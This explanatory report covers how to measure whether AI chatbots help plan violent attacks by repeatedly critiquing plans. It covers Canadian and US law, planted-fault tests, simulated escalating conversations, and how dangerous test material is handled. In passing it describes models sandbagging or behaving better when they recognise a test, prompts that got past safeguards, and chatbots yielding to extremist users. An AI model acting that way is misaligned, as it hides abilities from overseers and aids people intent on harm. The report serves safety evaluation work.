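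Another clause requires chatbot services to end a conversation at once if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service. *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, says that the crisis service must have a person available at the time, and calls the clause "almost certainly" a response to Tumbler Ridge. The clause would interrupt repeated feedback on an attack plan as soon as the user revealed the plan's purpose, but it would do little about a user who never revealed it.

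Companies would also have to publish safety plans. For social media services, these would have to include any criteria for notifying the police and the number of notifications, which is close to what Geist asked for. Penalties can reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, thinks the bill falls short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). An Epoch Times article on the bill's treatment of AI argues that unclear duties and large penalties will push companies to do more than the law asks. That fear seems reasonable, because a company can be penalized for failing to report but will rarely be penalized for a mistaken report. The government's legal review,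 Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

Bill C-34 is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. DLA Piper expects that all of the provisions could take years to come into force, even if Parliament passes the bill quickly.

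In the United States, federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to search for it. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life, but does not require it to. It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, and Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

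State laws on companion chatbots have focused on danger to the user. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a similar New York law took effect the following month. Neither law requires companies to tell the police about a user who threatens other people, nor would the federal proposal for annual reports to Congress on terrorists' use of AI.

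### Conversations that no company can see

Everything above depends on a provider that can read the conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider, however many rounds of criticism they ask for. The police may find the files if they seize the computer, but they usually need another reason to suspect its owner first. The "never acts" row of the table applies to these users, although the gains may be smaller if the model is a weaker critic.

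Strict monitoring could push planners in this direction. OpenAI says that after a run of safer answers in autumn 2025, the Tumbler Ridge attacker complained about the new version of ChatGPT, wrote that she would use another AI model, and cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90%. If that is accurate, the updates reduced both the help she could get from ChatGPT and what OpenAI could see of her plans. This would matter even if she 
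switched to another company's hosted model rather than an open-weight one, because one company's reviewers can't read another company's logs.

Careful planners are the most likely to move to services that aren't monitored, and they may also be the most likely to succeed. Monitoring will mostly catch people who are careless or don't expect anyone to look. There may be many of them, since attackers have often told friends about their plans.

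## How to test for repeated help without writing attack plans

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues gave people a single session to revise their plans with a model, and the outside tests of chatbots did not ask for criticism of a plan, so neither measured the effect of several rounds of criticism. Measuring it directly would mean having people write attack plans and improve them for days, which would produce plans that attackers could use. Testers can avoid this by measuring ability and willingness separately. They can have a model criticize a festival plan to see how well it finds faults, and simulate a conversation to see whether it keeps helping once the user's purpose turns violent.

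NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice guide of an international network of government AI testing bodies, similarly lists expert capability assessments, "propensity" evaluations of how likely a model is to respond in a certain way, and human uplift studies as different kinds of test. People can remove an open-weight model's safety training, so only a low ability score gives lasting reassurance about such a model.

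### Planting faults in a harmless plan

The ability test starts with a sound plan for something harmless, such as a food festival or a delivery of relief supplies after a flood. The plan should have many dependent steps, a tight budget and a deadline. Testers plant faults in it and keep a list of them. In the festival plan, the drinking water might arrive an hour after the gates open, the generator might be too small for the stalls listed on another page, and one volunteer might be due at both entrances at once. Some faults should be obvious from one sentence, while others should require comparing two parts of the plan or knowing something it leaves out. At least one should be serious enough to ruin the festival by itself. Testers should report the result for that fault separately, because a critic can find a dozen small faults and still miss it.

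Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, did this on a large scale, using two models to insert errors into published research papers and producing 713 paper-error pairs. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and they filtered out trivial edits. They chose peer-reviewed papers so that a model would be less likely to find a genuine mistake and get no credit for it. They also chose recent papers, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. For the same reason, testers should write a new festival plan for each test and keep it private.

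A planted fault can be easier to find than a real one if it contradicts the rest of the plan, for example when testers change the size of the crowd in one paragraph but leave the old figure in another. *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers planted errors in the instructions for building a physics model and also edited any explanatory text that mentioned the affected quantity. They did not tell the AI agent that there were errors to find, and they counted an error as found only if the agent's log identified it as a defect, named the relation it affected and proposed a correction.

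The number of complaints a critic may make also affects its score. GPT-5, the best of the five models that Xi and colleagues tested, included the planted error in its top three guesses 19% of the time and in its top ten 39% of the time. Those models are now well out of date, but extra guesses still give a critic an advantage. A critic that objects to everything will find every planted fault but waste its user's time on false alarms. The answer key should therefore also list some sound parts of the plan that look odd, such as a very early start that the plan explains elsewhere, so that testers can count how often the critic objects to them.

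The wording of the request matters too. Xi and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked simply to review a paper, but did better when told to look for errors. It is more realistic to let participants choose their own words, but models are easier to compare when everyone uses the same ones.

### Three groups and three rounds

After each round of revision, testers count the planted faults that remain and the new ones that the revision introduced. They use these counts to estimate both rates in the fault equation and to check whether the plan is still improving in the third round or has levelled off.

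To find out how much of the improvement comes from the model, testers need three groups that start with the same draft and have the same amount of time. People in the first group revise alone, those in the second can search the web, and those in the third have web search and the model. The table gives invented results for a draft with 15 planted faults, each of which lowers the score by five points out of 100.

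| | Planted faults left | New faults | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting draft | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Revision alone | 11 | 1 | 40 |
| Revision with web search | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| Revision with web search and a model | 4 | 4 | 60 |

People with the model improved the plan by 35 points, but only 10 of those are uplift. People working alone gained 15 points by going over the draft again, and web search added another 10. The Amazon study couldn't separate these effects because nobody in it revised without the model. The group with the model removed five more planted faults than the search group but also introduced three more new ones, so its plans ended up only two faults better.

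Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also having the model do the task by itself, which needs no volunteers. If the model alone scores 75 and people using it score 60, those people must be ignoring good advice or adding their own mistakes. If both score 60, the people may be copying what the model wrote.

An experiment using only language models shows why the group that revises without feedback is necessary. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models each write complete data science projects and revise them twice. When another model (or sometimes the same one) graded and commented on each draft, the average score rose from 58% to 73%. When the writers had the same extra time but no feedback, it rose to 65%, so nearly half of the gain required no feedback.

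Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, started at 4% and reached 45% with feedback but only 8% without it. Claude Opus 5.5 started at 93% and hardly changed with or without feedback. It is hard to measure how much a critic can help when the draft is already good, so the test plan needs plenty of faults.

Alexander also found that feedback repaired more of the broken projects but broke more of the working ones. About four-fifths of the final projects ran properly with or without feedback, so a tester who looked only at the totals would have concluded that it made no difference.

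### How many people the test needs

Suppose testers want to detect a difference of 10 points, or two faults, between two groups, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20. By the usual convention, they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (the power). The calculation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 10² ≈ 63

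The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Three groups need about 189 people. Detecting a difference of five points would take four times as many.

Vaccaro and colleagues think safety tests should aim for 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That raises the sample size to 104 per group. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide a real risk, so they want researchers to report results with and without them.

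Existing trials are often smaller than this. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift trials in fields from biosecurity to education. The median trial had 110 participants. With three equal groups and the same spread of scores, a trial of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

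A practice task can reduce the number of participants the test needs. Everyone first corrects a short plan without help, and the analysis adjusts for their scores. If practice scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment cuts the number needed for 80% power to about 32 per group.

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the model is harmless. Suppose each group has 63 people and the model group scores five points higher than the search group. The 90% confidence interval runs from about one point worse to 11 points better, so the trial has neither shown a benefit nor ruled out one of 10 points. If the difference is three points, the interval ends just below nine, and the testers can reasonably say that the uplift is less than 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this check, known as an equivalence test, whenever a trial finds no significant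 difference.

### Keeping the groups apart

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, because people in the comparison group can easily use a chatbot. If a fifth of the search group secretly used one and benefited as much as the model group, the measured difference would fall from 10 points to 8, and the testers would need about 98 people per group instead of 63. The researchers suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and a period after the trial in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

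*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, identifies the AI now included in search engines as a problem for comparison groups. Testers should allow AI-written search summaries if they want to know what a new model adds to the tools people already have, but block them if they want to know what AI adds altogether.

The model may also change during the trial. One of the researchers had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and a change like that partway through would make early and late participants hard to compare. Developers can prevent this by keeping one version available until the trial ends. The people marking the plans can do so without knowing which participants had a model, although the participants themselves will always know.

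Trials like this are too slow to repeat for every new model. According to METR, they can take many weeks, while companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using cheap automated tests to predict uplift, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. The planted-fault test could be one of these automated tests if the model reviewed the festival plan by itself.

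### Conversations in which the purpose becomes clear

Testers can measure willingness by having a simulated user hold a long conversation with the chatbot. The simulated user is usually another model working from an outline. It starts with an ordinary planning problem, expresses anger at someone, drops hints and eventually makes a violent purpose clear. Throughout the conversation, it asks for criticism of the plan.

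Testers can use a harmless document, such as an ordinary timetable and budget, and have the user announce a violent purpose. A model that keeps improving the document after that fails the test, but it has written nothing that would help an attacker. This method may slightly overstate models' willingness to help, because a harmless document gives them less reason to stop. For a safety test, overestimating that willingness is better than underestimating it.

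The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, and Digital Public Square, a Canadian nonprofit, are building a benchmark that includes much of what a test for repeated help needs. According to dpsorg, the work has three stages. First, the team writes scenarios that resemble messages from someone vulnerable to radicalisation, using public research on how such people talk. A simulated user then holds a conversation with each chatbot. Finally, judges score the whole conversation against criteria the team wrote with outside experts. The panel that checks the scenarios includes people who work directly with those leaving violent extremism and are better placed than most AI researchers to judge whether a simulated user sounds real.

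This benchmark covers conversations that glorify attacks, argue for extremism or justify violence over a grievance. It would need new scenarios to test criticism of plans, but the method could stay the same. The team planned to publish results later in 2026.

Test conversations have to be long enough for a model to give way gradually. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports on tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism. Nomi, a companion chatbot, gradually yielded to a user who complained about feminism, and after ten exchanges it said it would no longer defend feminism. A test of three or four messages could have missed this. Nomi gave way in an argument, which is different from helping with a plan, but a test of repeated help has to detect the same kind of gradual change.

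Before testing any model, several people should read only the user's messages in each conversation and mark the one where the user's purpose becomes clear. If they also read the chatbot's replies, they might see a sensible refusal and conclude that the purpose was already obvious. They will not always agree, so testers can report results for both the earliest and the latest message marked.

Every violent conversation also needs a harmless version with the same planning problem and the same angry messages, in which the user turns out to be writing a play, or calms down and continues with the festival. Without the harmless versions, a chatbot that refused to talk to anyone who was upset would get a perfect score.

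### Recording a category instead of the answer

Testers can record what a model did after the purpose became clear, then report whether it passed without keeping or publishing its answer.

| What the model should do | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Notice | Whether it mentions the change of purpose, and how many messages later |
| Stop | How many more times it criticises the plan |
| Stay stopped | Whether it starts again when the user persists, and after how many messages |
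| Point to help | Whether it suggests a crisis service or a person to talk to |

A record might show that the model identified the attack plan at once, gave one more answer, stopped, and started again three messages later. A developer could learn a lot from such a record, even though it would contain almost nothing about how to carry out an attack. A reply that opens with a refusal but then criticises the plan counts as criticism.

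Counting messages reveals more than a pass or a fail. Suppose a model has the same chance, s, of stopping at each message once the purpose is clear:

average number of further helpful answers = (1 − s) ÷ s

If s is 50%, the user gets one more answer on average, and if s is 20%, the user gets four more. Both models would fail many conversations, but only the model with an s of 20% would sustain a critique loop for long.

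A model that stops helping in all 300 test conversations and never resumes could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%. The rate could be higher if the conversations are variations on a few scenarios.

Testers should also record whether the model refused or another part of the product stopped the conversation. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four popular chatbots in long conversations about most of the kinds of harm that Canada's Bill C-34 covers. About one attempt in three ended with harmful content. When they put the same request to all four, Claude refused every version, Gemini supplied harmful content, and Meta's product blocked the conversation before it could start. Such a block protects the product's users but doesn't show how the underlying model would respond. Steel and colleagues therefore distinguish the consumer product from the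 system that software developers use. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) similarly suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product.

A test can measure whether a model is willing to help without measuring whether the help would work. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models would try to persuade people about subjects such as radicalisation. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Such large differences are informative even though the test did not require anyone to be persuaded.

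### Whether skill with festivals carries over

A model may be excellent at critiquing festival plans and know nothing useful about attacks. NIST's advice on testing safeguards partly addresses this problem by saying that a substitute task should be at least as easy as the harmful outcome it stands for. If a model can't improve a festival plan, a subject it has probably read a great deal about, it is unlikely to do better with an attack plan, which is rare and secret. A poor score is therefore fairly reassuring, while a good score shows only that the model might be able to help with attacks and is worth examining more closely.

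Using several substitutes would make the result more convincing. At least one should cover an unfamiliar subject, such as a festival on an invented island with its own laws and weather, because GPT-4 planned far worse when researchers disguised the familiar words in a puzzle. Another should include an opponent, which a food festival lacks. In a treasure hunt, for example, two teams can get in each other's way.

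Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more formal method. Researchers rate tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and available time, and use the ratings to calculate how similar two tasks are. They then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues set a low bar for a valid substitute. In the main text, they suggest that the substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, but in the appendix they require only a correlation of 0.25, which would explain about 6%. In their worked example, a substitute with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but the formula uses values they assumed for illustration. With the same values, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. The method is promising, but researchers need to replace the assumed values with measured ones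 before anyone relies on these probabilities.

The full method also requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which means having people write attack plans. Researchers can get partial evidence without doing so by checking whether uplift on festivals predicts uplift on relief deliveries and treasure hunts. They can then run the festival test on models that have already been through trials with attack plans, so nobody has to write new ones. Anthropic's trial ranked Opus 4 above Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 above Sonnet 3.7. If the festival test puts them in the same order, that is modest evidence that skill carries over to attack planning. Three models are too few to settle the question, though, and a ranking can't show how large the uplift would be.

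### When a model recognises a test

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can refuse or deliberately underperform in public evaluations, hiding abilities that appear only after release. This is less of a problem for the ability test than for most others, because a request to check a festival plan looks just like ordinary use. It is more of a problem for the willingness test, because a user who reveals a violent purpose in neat steps may not seem real, and a model that recognises the pattern could behave better than it would with a real user.

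Testers can mix the simulated conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share, then ask people and models to pick out the fakes. If they can't do much better than chance, the tested model probably can't either. Testers can also run each conversation twice, once with a note telling the model it is being tested. If the note makes no difference, the model either treats tests like real use or had already recognised the conversation as a test, so this check is useful only alongside the first. If the model behaves much better with the note, its scores without the note are less trustworthy.

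Models that recognise a test should mostly look safer than they are, because they may stop helping only for that reason. A good score therefore needs more checking than a bad one, since a model that keeps helping has shown that it is willing to, whether or not it recognised the test.

### Graders that make mistakes

Large tests need automatic graders, which can miss even serious faults. Alexander planted a different error in each of seven copies of a good data science project and had seven models mark each copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95%. The copy with secretly invented data averaged 14%, because the marking rules gave such projects zero. For the other six errors, including a false headline finding, the average stayed between 90% and 95%. One grader, Haiku 4.5, gave all eight versions full marks.

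The experiment compared only the marks, so the graders may have mentioned some of these errors in their comments. But the result is still a strong reason to check each planted fault against the key instead of asking a model for an overall score. Small changes in an overall score also mean little. When the same model marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost four points on average, and about half of the changes in marks after the final revision were smaller than the grader's own variation.

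Graders of conversations also disagree about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test whether models can be made to produce harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues then ran eight common graders on the same 1,040 answers from two older models. The graders agreed on 928 answers, nearly all harmless, but the 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that a human judge considered harmful. One grader rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, while the human judge saw little difference. Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes, such as flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

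Much of the rest came from confusing whether the model did what the user asked with whether the result could cause harm. Measuring ability and willingness separately keeps the two questions apart. In the simulated conversations, graders only have to decide whether the model kept criticising the plan after its purpose was clear. They don't have to guess how dangerous the criticism was, which would be hard for most people and for software.

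Wan and colleagues advise researchers to state their criterion, check the grader against a small sample that people have labelled, and consider using more than one grader for comparisons. The labelled sample matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a model really fails in 2% of conversations, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of the conversations in which the model behaved well:

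share flagged = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 ≈ 6.7%

The grader would make the model look more than three times as bad as it is, and nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. If testers know both error rates from the labelled sample, they can work backwards to the true figure:

true failure rate = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 2%

This correction works for an average over many conversations but can't show which flags are wrong. If testers want to give a developer examples of failures to fix, a person still has to read the flagged conversations.

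## Handling tests that involve dangerous material

Testing a model on a festival plan can't show whether its skill carries over to attack plans, so testers sometimes need people to work on realistic scenarios. Because the results may be useful to an attacker, the organisers have to limit what the test produces, who sees it and what they publish. Most guidance on these limits concerns chemical and biological weapons, but much of it would also suit tests involving more ordinary attacks.

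### What a test leaves behind

A single test can create a large amount of text. In the Amazon study, which found material uplift in one of its four weapon fields, the published group sizes imply 709 plans, 531 from the first day and 178 revised versions from the second. Participants also had nearly 7,000 conversations with the model, which contained 27,766 prompts and responses. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each prompt or response would need about 925 hours, or 23 working weeks.

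The reviewer couldn't save much time by restricting a few dangerous files and ignoring the rest. Gupta and colleagues used keywords to find conversations in which the model gave technical instructions. In every field, at least 96% of the model-assisted plans involved at least one such conversation. The method is crude because it counts any conversation in which a single response contains both an instructional word and a technical word. Many of these conversations may have been harmless, but someone would have to read them to find out.

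Finished plans are the most obvious danger, but prompts and transcripts can be dangerous too. A prompt that got past a model's safeguards may work again for someone else, and a transcript can contain correct information that the participant never put in the plan.

Experts' marks are only numbers, but they show which plans are best. Suppose 100 people each plan a festival in five stages, and every stage of every plan has a 20% chance of being sound:

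chance that one plan is sound throughout = 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The 100 plans have only about a 3% chance of including a good one. But for each stage, about 20 people will have got it right, and anyone with the marks for each stage can see who they are. The sound stages might not fit together, but the combination would probably still be better than any single plan. For this reason, NIST, in its draft guidance on misuse, tells organisations to consider how separate pieces of information could combine to cause harm.

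The Amazon study's instructions to experts were to grade the plans without supplying missing details or explaining which steps were wrong. This avoided a further danger, because a specialist's written corrections would have been better criticism of an attack plan than most attackers could get.

### Deciding whether the test is needed

NIST also recommends starting with tests that need few resources. A developer may be able to avoid a realistic trial by showing that its model does clearly worse than a widely used model whose risks are already well understood. Testing one difficult step can also be enough, since a model that can't help with that step is unlikely to help with the whole task.

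These shortcuts work best for weaker models. NIST says that leading models often match human experts in chemistry and biology on tests that are simpler than the real task. The most capable models are therefore the hardest to show to be safe without a realistic trial.

Organisers should also ask whether any result would change what the developer does. If the developer will apply its strongest safeguards anyway, the trial may add little useful information while creating more dangerous material.

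Testers can also produce less dangerous material by stopping early. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people who red team a model usually stop as soon as it produces something harmful. But this doesn't show whether anyone could use the answer, or what they could have done with a search engine. Continuing the test to measure uplift is worthwhile only if someone needs the result.

### Scenarios and participants

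Organisers can make a scenario safer by setting it in an invented place, asking for only one or two stages of the plan and assuming the others succeeded. But this can hide faults that appear only in a complete plan.

Amazon's participants planned most of the stages of an attack, with the weapon and target chosen in advance. Giving everyone in a field the same scenario made their plans comparable. It also made the plans more useful to anyone who stole them, because more than a hundred people had worked on the same problem. Participants first received a completed sample plan that showed how much detail to include. Gupta and colleagues do not say what the sample was about, but a plan for something harmless, such as a festival, could have shown the same level of detail.

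The study's registration form had questions about citizenship, age, military and other affiliations, education and experience with language models. Staff then checked each person by hand. The paper describes eligibility checks, such as whether someone had the right amount of scientific training, but does not mention background checks.

Such checks would have been worthwhile because participants in three of the four fields could plausibly have acted on a model's guidance. The study excluded people with no relevant training from those fields, partly on the grounds that they couldn't. Participants would also retain what they learned while writing a plan, even if the organisers deleted it.

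Limiting a trial to strictly vetted people would make it safer to run but less informative about beginners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people with security clearance may know far more than the attackers a study is meant to represent, and that an AI company's employees may be better with technology.

### Storage, access and destruction

A test that doesn't need the web can run on computers with no outside connection. An uplift trial usually needs the web because the comparison group uses a search engine, and every search leaves a record with the search provider. The organisers can still have participants write their plans on a separate computer from the one they search on.

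In the Amazon study, participants filled in a form in a shared online workspace, and staff later uploaded the plans to another platform for the experts. The plans were therefore in at least two systems, in addition to the conversation logs. Participants knew the model only by a false name, meant to hide its developer. This would also have made it harder for them to try the same requests on the released product.

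NIST suggests that developers protect a risky model from their own staff by logging what each employee does, giving access to only a few people and requiring two of them to be present. These measures would suit test material as well. Testers could also keep the plans, the marks and the key that links them in three different places, so that a thief who stole one would not have a ranked list. An expert who marks a single stage needs to see only that stage, though somebody still has to read whole plans to judge whether the parts fit together.

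Destroying the material is the surest protection, but once the plans are gone, nobody can check whether the experts marked them fairly. Fixing the model also requires at least some of the records. Amazon, for example, trained its model against the problems the study had found and then retested it. A sensible compromise would be to destroy the plans and transcripts, including backups, after an independent expert has re-marked a random sample and the repairs and retest are finished. The organisers should set a deadline before the trial begins, because they will always be able to find a reason to keep the files longer.

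Gupta and colleagues do not say how they stored the material, whether they destroyed it or whether an ethics board reviewed the study. They may have done all of this carefully, and some security details are better kept private. But they could have included a sentence on each point without reducing safety, and readers can't tell from the paper what precautions they took.

### What a public report should contain

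*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria, covering topics from the threat a test is meant to measure to how the developer interprets the results. A developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report.

The standard also accepts examples with the dangerous parts blacked out. A redacted question about a festival might ask the model to find the fault in [removed] that makes [removed] run late, with a note that a good answer has four steps and the question is average in difficulty. A reader would learn what kind of reasoning the test requires but not how to solve the problem.

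The table combines advice from STREAM and NIST with the points above about storage.

| Part of the test | Public report | Independent checker only |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Type of attacker, level of skill, stages covered | Full scenario |
| Tasks | Number, format, difficulty, a redacted example | Full text |
| Participants | Numbers, recruitment, training, steps against cheating | Evidence that vetting took place |
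| Model | Version, safeguards in place, tools | Prompts that got past safeguards |
| Results | Averages, uncertainty, comparison group | Marks for individual plans and stages |
| Conclusion | What result would have changed it, and any disagreements | Sensitive evidence behind it |
| Handling | Ethics review, storage period, date of destruction | Security arrangements |

The last row covers storage and destruction, which the standard's criteria do not. The standard's first version deals with fixed sets of questions and is not sufficient for uplift trials. Its advice on those trials is only provisional, and includes submitting the study to an ethics board and explaining how researchers chose the task. The criteria apply only to how a test is reported, so a developer could meet all of them with a badly designed test.

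NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is a second draft and describes its guidance as voluntary. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists the consultation as closed.

Actual reports have fallen well short of the standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave an example question, a full account of how testers got the best performance from the model, or specific results that would have changed the conclusion. All three reports predate the standard, which the researchers had helped to write. But they chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so other companies were probably doing worse.

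Some of the missing details were harmless and would have changed how readers saw the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. It used a version in which each question had one correct choice. When SecureBio, which designed the test, used a harder version that required finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden o3's improvement over o1.

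Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini had beaten them on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. One of the comparisons is uneven, because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing a model with experts is much more useful than comparing it with earlier models.

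Instructions to testers are a harder case. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods for probing AI systems. Some publications printed their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others did not describe them. In simulations, the instructions significantly affected how often attacks succeeded, so Feffer and colleagues argue that results mean little without them. Instead of the full text, they would accept a description of features such as length, the use of examples and how the instructions define harm, which would tell readers a good deal without giving anyone a script to copy.

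### How much to withhold

The best argument for withholding material is that nobody can take it back after publication. Even a vague report can draw attention to a possibility that few people had considered. NIST suggests that detailed scenarios, information about specific pathogens and risk estimates for particular scenarios may be better shared with a limited group.

The Amazon paper withholds the plans, the transcripts and the model's name, but it includes scenario details and scores for individual stages. Most readers could judge the study without the scenario details. The model's name would have been more useful, because without it outsiders can't tell which product the results apply to.

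Press coverage can undo a tester's precautions. Some articles about the chatbot study by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate reprinted harmful answers. Anyone could read them there without asking a chatbot, and improving the chatbot afterwards did not remove them. Reporters could have described in general terms the kind of help the chatbots gave and asked an independent expert to confirm that it was serious.

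Part of the argument for openness is that companies have distorted evidence about their own products when they controlled it. STREAM cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI company that designs, runs and marks its own safety test has a similar incentive to present the results favourably. It may also make honest mistakes that an outsider would notice.

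In practice the two sides conflict less than it may seem, because much of what the 2025 reports left out was not dangerous. Companies can publish expert scores, answer formats and the results that would have changed their conclusions without helping an attacker. The dispute is over prompts, examples and detailed marks, where an independent checker seems the best compromise. But readers have to trust that checker, who may miss an error that many readers would have caught, and they have less reason to trust one whom the company chose and paid.

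Testers can also tell the developer about a weakness before publishing, which gives the developer a chance to fix it. This works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones.

### The law and independent testers

Testers outside the AI companies could break the law just by saving a chatbot's harmful answers. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose.

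The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and since 2019 it has stated that this includes academic research and work as a journalist. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. University researchers and reporters therefore have a fairly strong defence. The Act does not mention AI safety testing, so a charity, a company or a hobbyist might have to persuade a jury that their reason was a good one. A dated test plan and an ethics board's approval would help. Recording only the category of each answer would also help, because the tester would have less material to explain.

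In the United States, export controls and federal rules on dangerous biological research may limit what people can communicate about chemical and biological tests, according to NIST.

Testing can also break company rules. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards without permission, and doing so is unauthorised use under NIST's draft. Researchers who pose as teenagers, as CNN's did, may also break rules about giving accurate account details. A company can close the accounts of researchers who break its rules and, in principle, sue them. Its monitoring system may also be unable to distinguish a simulated attacker from a real one, so a lower threshold for police referrals would increase the risk of police visiting a researcher.

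NIST proposes that developers publish a safe harbour policy promising not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. It also suggests that developers give vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards, and waive the terms of service for people they ask to test their safeguards.

A safe harbour of this kind would remove much of the risk that company rules pose to researchers, but a company can't waive criminal law. Governments could address this by naming approved safety testing as a reasonable excuse. The safe harbour also gives the company some control over independent research, because its reporting rules could delay publication of an embarrassing result. A fixed time limit, after which researchers may publish whether or not the company has responded, would help.

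### Strain on people who read violent material

Much of the relevant evidence comes from people who view images. Feinstein, Audet and Waknine (2014), in *Witnessing images of extreme violence*, surveyed 116 journalists who handled photos and videos sent in by the public. Those who saw violent images more often reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and depression. How often they saw the images mattered more than how long they had done the work. A survey can't show that the images caused the symptoms, and reading a plan may be less distressing than watching a video of someone's death.

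However, the Amazon study's 67 experts each marked about 42 plans on average, because at least four experts marked each plan, for a total of more than 2,800 readings. If the finding about journalists also applies to text, organisers should limit how often each person reads such material. Gupta and colleagues suggest having AI systems mark plans first and experts check the marks, mainly to save money. This could also reduce how much people read, but it would put the plans on another system.

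Writing a plan may be harder on people than marking one. Amazon's participants received about a page on the attacker's life, grievances and path to extremism, then spent six hours writing a plan in the first person. This might upset some people, and a few might find the character's grievances persuasive. Each participant had a facilitator who checked in with them, helped with technical problems and reviewed the finished plan, but the paper does not report whether anyone asked how participants were coping or offered support afterwards. Organisers should at least describe the task honestly before people sign up, pay those who stop early, and contact everyone a few weeks after the task.
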